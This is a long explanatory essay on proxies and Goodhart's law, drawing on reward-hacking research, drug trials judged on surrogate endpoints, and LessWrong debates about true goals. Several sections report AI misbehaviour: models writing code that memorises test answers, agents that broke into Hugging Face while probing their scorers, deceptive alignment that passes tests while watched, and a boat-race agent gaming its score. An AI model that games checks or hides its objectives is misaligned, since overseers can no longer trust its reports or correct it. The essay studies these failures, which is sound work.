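The gains are relative to the base policy, and σ_f and σ_g are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For a single choice, it is the new policy's probability of picking an option divided by the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's picks, minus 1.

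In the hundred-option example, suppose the base policy is a random pick, worth 49.5 points on average. Picking the option with the highest proxy value from ten random ones gives a χ² of about 4.5. The formula then guarantees a gain of at least 22 points, and the real gain is 32. Picking the highest from all hundred raises χ² to 99. The formula then allows a loss of up to 51 points, and the real loss is 49.5. So a correlation of 0.94 is good enough for mild selection, but it guarantees nothing useful when the proxy is fully maximised.

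*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, which gives a slightly stronger guarantee. For the choice among ten, the guaranteed gain rises to about 23 points. For the choice among all hundred, the largest possible loss is exactly 49.5, so no true reward with the same average, spread and correlation with the proxy would make full maximisation turn out worse than it does in the hundred-option example.

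Both guarantees cover only policies that stick to things the base policy sometimes does. The correlation gives no information about any other behaviour, for which the true reward could be arbitrarily low. Applying the guarantees also requires knowing r, which normally means measuring the true reward for a sample of ordinary behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach by training programs on a proxy with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the most successful type and strength of penalty. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

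| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

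Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. With the best penalty, every program did better than the base policy, but that is a low standard. In the pandemic simulation, training on the proxy achieved only about a fifth of the gain from training on the true reward. In the tomato grid, training on the proxy did better than training on the true reward, which can happen when a learner is limited.

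The penalties worked best when they applied to both a program's actions and the situations it ended up in. In the insulin simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step eventually left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues report that their programs did better in the worst case than this method in five simulations, though they trained them for the worst case. Their programs also had higher and steadier average rewards across a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence.

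### Drugs that improved the proxy

Medicine has the best evidence on proxies outside computing, because researchers can randomly assign treatments and count deaths. Doctors call a proxy for a patient's health a *surrogate endpoint*. Surrogate endpoints can make a trial shorter, smaller and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

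After a heart attack, many people have ventricular arrhythmias, abnormal heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that these arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of dying from heart problems. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the arrhythmias well. American regulators approved the drugs for severe cases before anyone had tested whether they prevented deaths, and more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them.

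The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested the drugs on people who had had heart attacks. The researchers enrolled only patients whose arrhythmias a drug could suppress, and randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo. So the proxy had improved for everyone who took part. According to Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, after an average of ten months

- 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%)
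- 26 of the 743 patients on a placebo had died (3.5%)

There was about one extra death for every 21 patients treated with encainide or flecainide. The researchers stopped both drugs early, and later found that moricizine also raised the risk of death. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on encainide or flecainide, compared with 16 on placebo, although both drugs were meant to treat it.

Fleming and DeMets sum up the problem as "A correlate does not a surrogate make," and describe several ways a surrogate can fail. It may accompany the disease without being part of what harms the patient. The disease may also do harm by routes the treatment doesn't affect, or the treatment may work by a route that doesn't affect the surrogate. Most important, in their view, the treatment can have effects unrelated to the disease. They admit that even in hindsight they can only speculate about which of these explains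 a particular case.

The quality of a surrogate also depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Choosing a treatment because it lowered cholesterol would therefore have saved lives with simvastatin, but not with some of the earlier treatments.

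### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice had already proposed a stricter standard than correlation in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate should be such that if a treatment has no effect on the true outcome, a test on the surrogate will find no effect either. His criteria for checking this are usually given as four:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
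2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate is related to the true outcome.
4. Once one knows how the surrogate has changed, knowing which treatment the patient had does not help to predict the true outcome.

The arrhythmia drugs fail the fourth. Patients who took them died more often than those on a placebo, which should not have happened if suppressing arrhythmias had captured everything the drugs did. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

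*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the fourth criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that it is also hard to test, because a single trial usually has too few patients to confirm that a treatment has no effect on the true outcome beyond its effect on the surrogate. A trial large enough to confirm this would often have measured the true outcome well enough to make the surrogate unnecessary.

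Other critics argue that the criteria are too weak, because a surrogate can meet them without reliably showing what a treatment does. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose fit people have high levels of a substance in their blood, and a drug also raises the level. Treated patients with a given level are then likely to be less fit than untreated patients with the same level. If the drug also helps in some other way, that benefit could offset their lower fitness, and the fourth criterion would seem to hold when it doesn't.

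Statisticians have therefore looked for other tests. One is to check across many trials whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the true outcome most. This is closer to how people use a proxy, because it measures what happens when someone deliberately changes the proxy. But a new drug may have side effects that none of the earlier ones had, and the arrhythmia drugs show how much that can matter. The fourth criterion is still useful as a reminder to ask how else the things that raise a proxy could affect the goal.

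### A procedure

Anyone who wants to evaluate a proxy can go through the following steps.

1. *Name the original goal.* For the arrhythmia drugs it was survival.
2. *Name the baseline.* This should include doing nothing, pursuing the goal directly, and using any other proxy that is available. Patients on a placebo provided the baseline that showed the drugs were harmful.
3. *Name the optimiser and its pressure.* Say who or what will pursue the proxy, how many options it will compare, and what it can do to raise the proxy.
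4. *Measure the goal separately from the proxy.* Do this for the options that the optimiser picks at the intended pressure, and keep some of the measurements out of the selection.
5. *Choose the proxy and the pressure that achieve the most of the goal.* If none of them does better than the baseline, don't use a proxy.
6. *Retest when any of these changes.* A stronger optimiser or a new way of raising the proxy can make an old result worthless.

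Step 4 is easy to get wrong. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of another arrhythmia drug, lorcainide. After six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients on the drug who could still be measured had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on a placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia and noted that they hadn't designed the trial to study survival. They had counted the deaths but judged the drug by its effect on arrhythmia, a proxy they could measure only in survivors.

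Step 6 applies to bad results as well as good ones. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines went too far after the arrhythmia trial by advising against this whole class of drugs for people with other kinds of heart disease. The trial studied heart attack survivors, few of whom had had their blocked arteries treated. It gave good reason to be suspicious of the drugs in other patients, but it didn't measure their effects in those patients.

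### When the goal is slow or expensive to measure

A few measurements of the goal can be enough for this procedure, so people can still use a proxy to avoid most of the measuring. The hundred-option example took only two. Similarly, in medicine, Fleming and DeMets say that researchers can use surrogates in small early trials to find promising treatments, but should then test those treatments on the true outcome. Manyara and colleagues advise researchers who use a surrogate as their main outcome to consider recording the true outcome too.

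If the goal can be observed only late, one can use the proxy provisionally while tracking the goal. American regulators did this with flosequinan, a drug that helped people with heart failure to exercise. They approved it for patients whom other drugs didn't help, on condition that the manufacturer complete a trial that counted deaths. In the trial, the drug raised the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Some patients were harmed in the meantime, so this approach makes more sense when the possible damage is small or reversible, or when the alternatives are very bad.

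If the goal is too expensive to measure even once, one can combine the effect on the proxy with other evidence about how the proxy relates to the goal. *Accounting for treatment by center interaction in sample size determinations* discusses a trial of a device meant to prevent premature birth. Testing directly whether the device kept babies alive and well would have required far too many births, so the researchers planned to measure its effect on premature birth, then use data from another trial to estimate how much that would improve the babies' health. The estimate assumes the device has no other effect on the babies. That assumption failed for the arrhythmia drugs, so it is better to treat the result as a reason to continue than as proof.

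Sometimes there is no such evidence either. The person can then only limit how hard she optimises the proxy and stay close to behaviour whose results she already knows.

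## How can indirect pursuit be told apart from a change of goal?

Nora and Tess both study for five hours and sleep for five before every exam, and both score 0.43. Nora sleeps because it raises her score. Tess began sleeping before exams for the same reason, but she has come to like sleep for its own sake and would now go to bed regardless of its effect on her score. Nobody could tell them apart by watching them on an ordinary night or by comparing their results.

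Means often become ends in this way. People save money to spend it later, and a few become misers who hate spending it. *Terminal vs instrumental*, an entry on LessWrong, distinguishes the two by how a person arrives at a preference. Someone who gets into a car to get somewhere derives that preference from what will happen later, while someone who enjoys chocolate can want it for its own sake. If the university cancels the exam in the morning, Nora has given up five hours for nothing, but Tess has still had what she wanted.

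### Taking away the benefit

One way to tell them apart is to change the situation so that sleep no longer helps, and see who still goes to bed. Suppose a pill makes people as alert in the morning as eight hours of sleep would. The score then depends only on the share of the course a student knows, which is h/(h + 4) after h hours of study. Nora takes the pill, studies for ten hours and scores 0.71. Tess also takes it, but she sleeps for five hours, studies for the other five and scores 0.56.

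Most people are probably somewhere in between. With the pill, a student loses about 2.2 percentage points by sleeping for one hour, another 2.6 by sleeping for a second, and just over 3 more by sleeping for a third. If she is willing to lose at most 3 points for an hour of sleep, she sleeps for two hours. The test can therefore measure how much she values sleep for itself, and a student who gives up sleep when she would lose many points by sleeping may still value it a little.

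Continuing to use a means doesn't prove that the goal has changed. Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the supermarket has none left. Someone who doesn't know this will still go. Likewise, Nora will keep sleeping until she learns about the pill. She may also continue for a while afterwards because she doesn't trust it or can't break the habit.

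It therefore also helps to offer new ways of getting the means. A student who sleeps out of habit goes to bed at the usual time and does nothing more to get sleep. Tess, however, buys thicker curtains and stops going to morning lectures. Habit doesn't explain why she finds new ways to get more sleep, even when they lower her marks.

### How training can turn a means into an end

Designers can produce a program like Tess without intending to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers trained programs that themselves search for plans that score highly on some objective. In a simplified form, training looks for

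θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the program's internal weights, and π_θ for how a program with those weights behaves. O_base is the objective by which the designers score that behaviour, and O_mesa is the objective that the program itself pursues. The designers' score depends on O_mesa only through behaviour, so training cannot distinguish two programs that behave alike for different reasons.

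Hubinger and colleagues call a program *proxy-aligned* if it pursues a proxy for the designers' objective and does well in training as a result. In their example of two cleaning robots, one maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This leaves the floor clean until the robot gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. The other maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to vacuum the floor, but later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The sweeping robot cleans the floor as a side effect of pursuing its goal, while the vacuuming robot cleans it as a means to its goal. Both do good work only until they find a better way to pursue their goals than cleaning.

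Training might favour a proxy because it is easier to pursue than the real objective. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, but it has produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about descendants would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chance of having children twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid it without that calculation. Many proxies will also usually fit the training equally well, and some will be simpler than the real objective.

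This argument is about what could happen and includes no estimate of how often. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had a complete theory of when programs learn proxies. They also suggested that a program might learn to pursue proxies first and the real objective later, in which case more training would sometimes help.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced such failures on purpose. In the video game CoinRun, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the trained program still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*,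 where a program keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

The share of coins a program collects can be a misleading sign of whether it is pursuing them, because even a program that ignores coins will often run into one. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position was random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

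A little variety in training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the program go for coins anywhere in the level. But a program that learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training, so there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

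Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is closer to Tess's case. Their program needed keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a program did well if it picked up every key and opened chests along the way. The researchers then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The program made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay made the reward worth less. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

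A program can also do badly in a new situation because it has lost its skills. To distinguish this from pursuing a different goal, Langosco and colleagues tested whether a program's path fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a fixed routine. On a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a program was pursuing a goal when it reliably went to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 for a program that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

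### Does a program trained on reward want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that a program that learns from rewards need not aim at reward. A reward during training strengthens whatever in the program led to the behaviour that earned it. In CoinRun that was apparently a tendency to run to the right, which the program could have without representing reward at all.

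Turner calls a program a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser takes the reward and leaves the pizza. Like the pill, this test forces a choice between two things that usually go together.

A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to methods that adjust a program's tendencies directly from the rewards it receives, without a model of the world to plan with. A program that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest does aim at predicted reward, because its designers built it to. Critics say the essay is also wrong about language models, which they think optimise reward. Turner now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model is trained on text about rewards before it starts to receive any. Training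 with rewards could then strengthen a tendency to seek them.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* separates a target state, which someone steers towards, from a success metric, which provides the feedback that shapes what she does in future. A program only steers once its training has ended, whereas people steer and learn at the same time. Nora's marks affect how she prepares for her next exam even if, on the night itself, she is thinking only about getting to bed.

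There is some evidence that language models don't readily go after the reward itself. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting the code that scored it, and the model rewrote it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. But a model could leave the code alone and still be a reward optimiser, if it chose each answer for the reward it would bring.

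### High scores that nobody wanted

Language models have much more often raised their scores without changing the scoring. In 2025, models asked to write code that would pass certain tests sometimes wrote code that just contained the answers. For example, if the tests for a sorting function use three particular lists, a function that stores the three sorted lists passes every test but cannot sort a fourth list.

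Whether the model has succeeded depends on whether we judge it by the written objective of passing the tests or by the original goal of having a function that sorts.

| Case | Objective as written | Original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Function that sorts any list | Achieved | Achieved |
| Function with three memorised answers | Achieved | Missed |
| Function that sorts any list, but one test is faulty | Missed | Achieved |
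| CoinRun program after the coin has moved | Often missed | Often missed |

Memorising answers optimises the test score but not the function. An unexpected route can still optimise the goal. Novelty search was an unexpected way to get a robot out of a maze, but it was acceptable because getting out was all that anyone wanted.

The memorised answers and the CoinRun failure need different remedies. In the sorting example, the designers should improve the tests, for instance by using new lists each time. In CoinRun, the reward was already right, since it came only from collecting the coin. The program needed training levels in which running to the right was not enough to get the coin.

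A high score is also weak evidence of why a model pursued it. A model that memorises answers may have passing the tests as its goal, may have misread the request, or may have concluded that the user cares only about the tests. Its written reasoning doesn't settle the matter even if it mentions reward, because the model may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems.

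METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem on a larger scale when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their tasks were scored, rather than to find the answers. But understanding a scorer is normally a means to a better score, so the finding doesn't show whether a good score was the agents' final aim or a means to some further one.

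### The conditions that come with a means

The person who wrote the sorting tests values passing them only as a means. She wants a function that passes because it sorts, doesn't delete her files, and can be read by her colleagues. She may never have thought to write these conditions down.

Some AI safety researchers argue that such conditions make means and ends different in kind. Someone who pursues a means also wants the rest of her plan to work, so she won't get the means in a way that spoils the plan, whereas someone who pursues an end has no further plan to spoil. Nora goes to bed, but she sets an alarm and avoids sleeping pills that would leave her drowsy in the exam. If Tess cared only about sleep, she would turn off the alarm and take the pills.

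We can also use this to tell indirect pursuit from a change of goal while sleep is still useful. But the condition has to be the right one. For example, Tess may set an alarm because she has a train to catch.

The researchers hope to use the idea to make AI safer. Suppose several flatmates share a textbook and are working towards a group mark. A flatmate who wants the group to do well puts the book back where the others can find it and tells them if she has to take it out. Similarly, an AI that treated its task as a means would avoid using up what other plans need, make its actions easy to follow, and accept correction. Since many goals call for much the same precautions, the researchers suggest that one might build an AI with no final goal, only goals that come with these conditions.

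Critics reply that the flatmates would cooperate anyway because they want the same result, and that nothing in the example protects an outsider, such as the neighbour they keep awake. The researchers accept that a shared goal explains much of the cooperation, but they expect the most commonly needed precautions to protect outsiders too, because outsiders' plans also depend on things like money and space.

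Another objection is that an AI without a final goal has nothing to check its steps against. It would have to rely on the precautions alone, and these could easily be too strict or too loose. For example, a university that closes its library for a month to add desks disrupts every student's work, though the students may be better off in the end. An AI that never obstructed anyone's plans could not close the library, and one that made exceptions would need a way to decide which were worth making.

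Some aims probably also don't fit neatly as either indirect pursuit or a change of goal. Railton's tennis player, for example, loved the game for itself, but only on condition that loving it that way helped him to win.

The argument describes well how a sensible planner treats a means, but it doesn't show that training produces sensible planners. In Langosco and colleagues' game, keys were useful only for opening chests, but the program kept collecting them long after it had enough.

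### What behaviour cannot settle

Tests like the pill rule out only the alternatives someone has thought of. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A program that maximises light and one that maximises button presses will press the button equally often. Disconnecting the button would distinguish these two programs, but it wouldn't distinguish a program that maximises light from one that maximises the reading on a light sensor. That would take another test, perhaps shining a torch at the sensor.

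If an agent stops doing something once it learns that it doesn't work, the behaviour was a means to some goal, but stopping doesn't show which one. Another of Hubinger and colleagues' robots has the goal of minimising the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and it stops once it learns that cleaning only moves the dirt. Cleaning was always a means to reducing the amount of stuff, not to having a clean room.

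Even the intended goal may be unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward during training was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on which the designers wanted.

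A capable program might also pass a test and behave differently afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *deceptive alignment* for a program that has a different objective from its designers' but learns to behave as though it shared theirs. Suppose Tess's parents pay her rent only while they believe she puts her exams first. If they offer her the pill and watch what she does, she may well pass their test by studying all night, but she will go back to bed as soon as they stop watching.

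Looking inside a program can help tell the two apart. The CoinRun program had two parts, a *critic* that predicted future reward and an *actor* that chose the moves. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. This is strong evidence that the critic had learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

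But the critic's predictions didn't account for everything the program did. They were highest next to the end wall, where the coin had been in training. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Anyone who had inferred the program's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall. The two parts had learned different proxies, so there may be no single goal inside a program, and researchers need to check what they find inside it against what it does.

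Training records can show what earned the reward. In the lamp example, the reward arrives ten seconds after the press, so the records show that it came from the light, but not whether the program learned to pursue the light or the button. The records are more useful for finding things that always occurred together in training, because a test has to separate them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR recommends asking whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but for CoinRun, a list of the coin's position in each training level would have been enough to suggest moving it.

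## What if the original goal is itself only a proxy?

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun knew that the program had learned the wrong goal because they had chosen the intended goal themselves. People are often less sure what they want. The student judges her night by her exam score, but she wants the score to get a job, and the job to have a good life, which she couldn't define. If she got full marks by memorising past papers and learned nothing, she might decide that the score had been only a proxy.

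### The recursive argument

The blogger nostalgebraist, whose argument Kaj_Sotala quoted on LessWrong, thinks this makes it hard to explain what is wrong with maximising a proxy. The argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose Alice follows a cautious rule of thumb, while Bob works out the best plan according to his model of the world and carries it out.

1. To persuade a doubter that Alice's method is better, one has to show that it gets better results.
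2. That takes a standard for judging results, and the most convincing standard is a score. For example, Alice ends up with more money than Bob.
3. A score has a highest achievable value, which now looks like the true target. Alice has simply turned out to be better than Bob at getting close to it.
4. But any score that one can write down has, on close inspection, the same kind of defect as the proxy it was meant to correct. Money is a proxy too.
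5. So the case against trusting a written score depends on trusting another one.

nostalgebraist doesn't conclude that Bob is right, only that it is hard to talk about a proxy missing the target unless there is a true target to miss.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks. A doctor can use a thermometer to show that one fever treatment works better than another without believing that the coldest patient is the healthiest. Likewise, we can use money to compare Alice with Bob without thinking that the most money possible would be best. The comparison only requires that more money is better over the range between their two results.

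### Moving in small steps

nostalgebraist's advice to someone like Bob is to "chill out". He should use a strategy that works better when his model is wrong, and should not jump to a computed optimum without passing continuously through what lies between. Demski liked this advice, though he admitted that neither he nor nostalgebraist knew what it meant formally.

A comment by Shmi suggests one practical meaning. It compares Bob to an amplifier with no feedback circuit, which goes straight to the limit of its output, and recommends moving cautiously and checking the results. Suppose the student has only ever slept seven to nine hours a night, and extending the trend in a straight line suggests that she would get the most done in a term by sleeping three. If she cuts her sleep to three hours at once, she relies entirely on that line. If she cuts it by half an hour a week, she can stop when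 a week goes worse than the one before, without needing a formula for a good week.

She does need to notice the difference, though people who slept too little in the laboratory were largely unaware of how much their attention had declined. Small steps can also keep someone from a better result if things have to get worse first. For example, a person in a Chinese finger trap has to push their fingers further in to get out, so they will never escape if they turn back whenever they seem to be getting more stuck.

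### Does a true goal exist?

In the comments on Kaj_Sotala's post, Brendan Long objected that a goal can exist even if nobody can measure it. Suppose he donates to a charity that promises to reduce the official number of COVID-19 cases. The charity could spend the money bribing people not to report cases. Long wants fewer actual cases, which he considers a well-defined goal. Kaj_Sotala replied that Long probably wants fewer cases in order to prevent deaths or help society, and that anyone who follows such a chain of reasons far enough is likely to reach something that isn't well defined. Demski added that someone who writes down a "true goal" and a "proxy" has probably written down two proxies, one better than the other.

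In the charity case, bribery doesn't reduce actual cases, prevent deaths or help society, so Long can object to it whichever of these he ultimately wants. But a stranger plan could achieve one of these goals and not the others. Long mentions that an AI could bring the official number to zero by killing everyone, which would also bring actual cases to zero. He rules this out by requiring the method to pass "a filter defined by my brain", so part of his well-defined goal is something he hasn't written down.

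Dagon suggested that a person's true goal might have millions or billions of terms, that it is only partly specified, and that introspection doesn't fully reveal even that part. Davidmanheim doubted that people's wants are coherent enough to add up to such a goal. He gave the example of a child with one dollar in a sweet shop who wants everything and will be upset afterwards whatever she buys. He thinks her problem is that she hasn't worked out what she wants, not that she has a bad proxy for it.

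Davidmanheim was even more confident that groups lack a coherent goal, and cited Arrow's theorem. It proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions at once. For example, suppose three flatmates rank their choices for dinner like this:

- Ann: pizza, curry, noodles
- Ben: curry, noodles, pizza
- Cat: noodles, pizza, curry

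Suppose three people are choosing dinner. Two of them prefer pizza to curry, two prefer curry to noodles, and two prefer noodles to pizza, so majority voting doesn't give a best dinner. Still, all three would rather have any of these than go hungry, so incoherent wants make only some comparisons impossible.

### Proxies that are good enough

A commenter called betulaster described getting through university by studying question banks and past papers instead of the subjects. betulaster felt like a fake and confessed to a professor, who said that most students did the same. The professor thought that students could cheat on a well-designed exam only if they were intelligent enough to pass it fairly. betulaster concluded that a well-chosen proxy may withstand attempts to game it, even if it is never the final goal.

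Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what people are able and willing to do to raise it. The professor may well be right about students who study past papers, but his exam would not protect against a student who stole the exam paper.

*Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on the theory behind AI safety, argues that some targets keep working however hard they are optimised. Suppose a device leaks a radio signal, and its designers want the leak to reveal nothing about the device's internal signals. Reducing the correlation between the two to zero is not enough. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal is its square, the correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0. *Mutual information*, which detects every kind of statistical dependence, is 0.92 bits in this example. If the designers reduce it to zero,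 no eavesdropper can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

This is a good counterexample to step 4, since the designers have written down exactly what they wanted from the radio. But they probably wanted it to protect their secrets, and someone who learns nothing from the radio can still break into the office.

*trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, a newsletter post about management, similarly claims that if a manager directly measures the output she cares about, the measurement isn't a proxy, so nobody can game it. That is reasonable for someone who orders a thousand nails and counts them. It is less helpful to the student, because her exam score is an output she can measure exactly but wants mainly for other reasons.

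### Goals that change

Demski's own reply was that a person can act well without a permanent goal function. She can write down a function that roughly represents her preferences, as long as she stops using it when they change. Suppose that at 18 the student lists what she wants from a career and gives salary the most weight. By 25 she cares more about her colleagues than about salary. If she still chooses jobs by the list, she is maximising a proxy, even though the list was accurate when she wrote it.

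Neth defends a similar kind of revision. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence, sceptics often say the test didn't measure what they really meant, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks this is often reasonable, because a system that passes without being generally intelligent reveals a flaw in the test. It is less reasonable if the sceptics would have said the same about any test a machine passed.

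Allowing the goal to change makes it harder to say when a change is a mistake. Tess, who came to love sleep more than her marks, has revised her preferences too. Nothing has gone wrong by her new preferences, and her parents can object only by appealing to a standard she no longer accepts.

### Knowing only that the proxy is imperfect

Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes the classic response to having no perfect objective, which is to represent uncertainty about what is valuable. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, shows that this uncertainty can make no difference at all. Let V be the proxy, U the true goal, and W = U − V the error. If a program considers every possible error exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and

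average of U = V + average of W = V

So a program that knows its proxy is imperfect, and nothing else, will still maximise the proxy.

Armstrong's example is a factory that should make nails but counts straight pieces of metal. Suppose the factory has three plans, and the program assigns equal probability to two possible true goals. The errors under the second goal are the exact opposite of those under the first. The figures are invented and given in thousands.

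| Plan | Pieces of metal (V) | First possible goal | Second possible goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Double production | 20 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Use all the metal in the region | 1,000 | 5 | 1,995 | 1,000 |

By the average, the program should use all the metal. But people who worry about Goodhart's law believe something more specific, that maximising the proxy would leave them worse off than carrying on as they are. In Armstrong's terms,

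W(carry on) − W(maximise V) > V(maximise V) − V(carry on)

The right-hand side is 1,000 − 10 = 990. The left-hand side is 995 for the first possible goal and −995 for the second, so the program can rule out the second. It then doubles production, the best plan under the first goal. Armstrong points out that a more powerful program can raise V further, which makes the right-hand side larger and the condition harder to meet. A more powerful program therefore learns more from being told that maximising would be harmful.

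A commenter objected that the condition concerns only the plan with the highest proxy value. Suppose the factory could also get 999,000 pieces by using another region's metal, and the program thinks the errors in that plan are unrelated to those in the first. It would still expect 999,000 nails from the second plan and would choose it. So the program also has to know that similar plans tend to fail in similar ways.

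Another commenter, Gordon, questioned whether one can always subtract V from U, and gave his own sense of beauty as an example. He could compare a formula for it with what he says about particular paintings, but what he says is only a measurement of what he feels. Armstrong's method requires a list of possible true goals, expressed in numbers, and their probabilities. Someone who doubts that there is any true goal will find these hard to supply.

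### Wants that hold within a range

In a series of essays on the problem that ends with *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner tries to do without a single true goal. He treats preferences as parts of the models we use to understand people. "She wants to do well in her exam" is a useful model of the student on an ordinary night. Other models may fit her behaviour equally well but differ on whether she would want a surgeon to implant the whole course in her brain. There may be no fact about which is right, because nothing in her life so far has distinguished them.

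On this view, overoptimisation goes wrong by pushing the world into situations where the models no longer apply or agree. Steiner's theoretical proposal is to learn many separate models of the world and compare the human preferences they imply. A program could then act confidently where the models agree and hold back where they don't. This wouldn't help if all the models made the same mistake.

Whether a proxy is good enough to optimise depends partly on the range of things the program can do. When OpenAI trained a program to maximise its score in a boat race, it went round in circles collecting the same bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a program trained on the score plays extremely well. The score is an imperfect measure of skill there too, because the bricks at the back are worth more, but the program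 can only move a paddle, and no way of moving it earns a high score without good play.

### How much does "better" require?

Neth's conditions for when a proxy does harm require different amounts of knowledge about the true goal.

| Claim | What one has to know |
|---|---|
| Maximising the proxy will miss the best outcome | Which outcomes are best |
| Maximising the proxy will leave things worse than now | Whether the present is better than the outcomes it could lead to |
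| The true goal is worth finding, despite the cost | How much better one outcome is than another |

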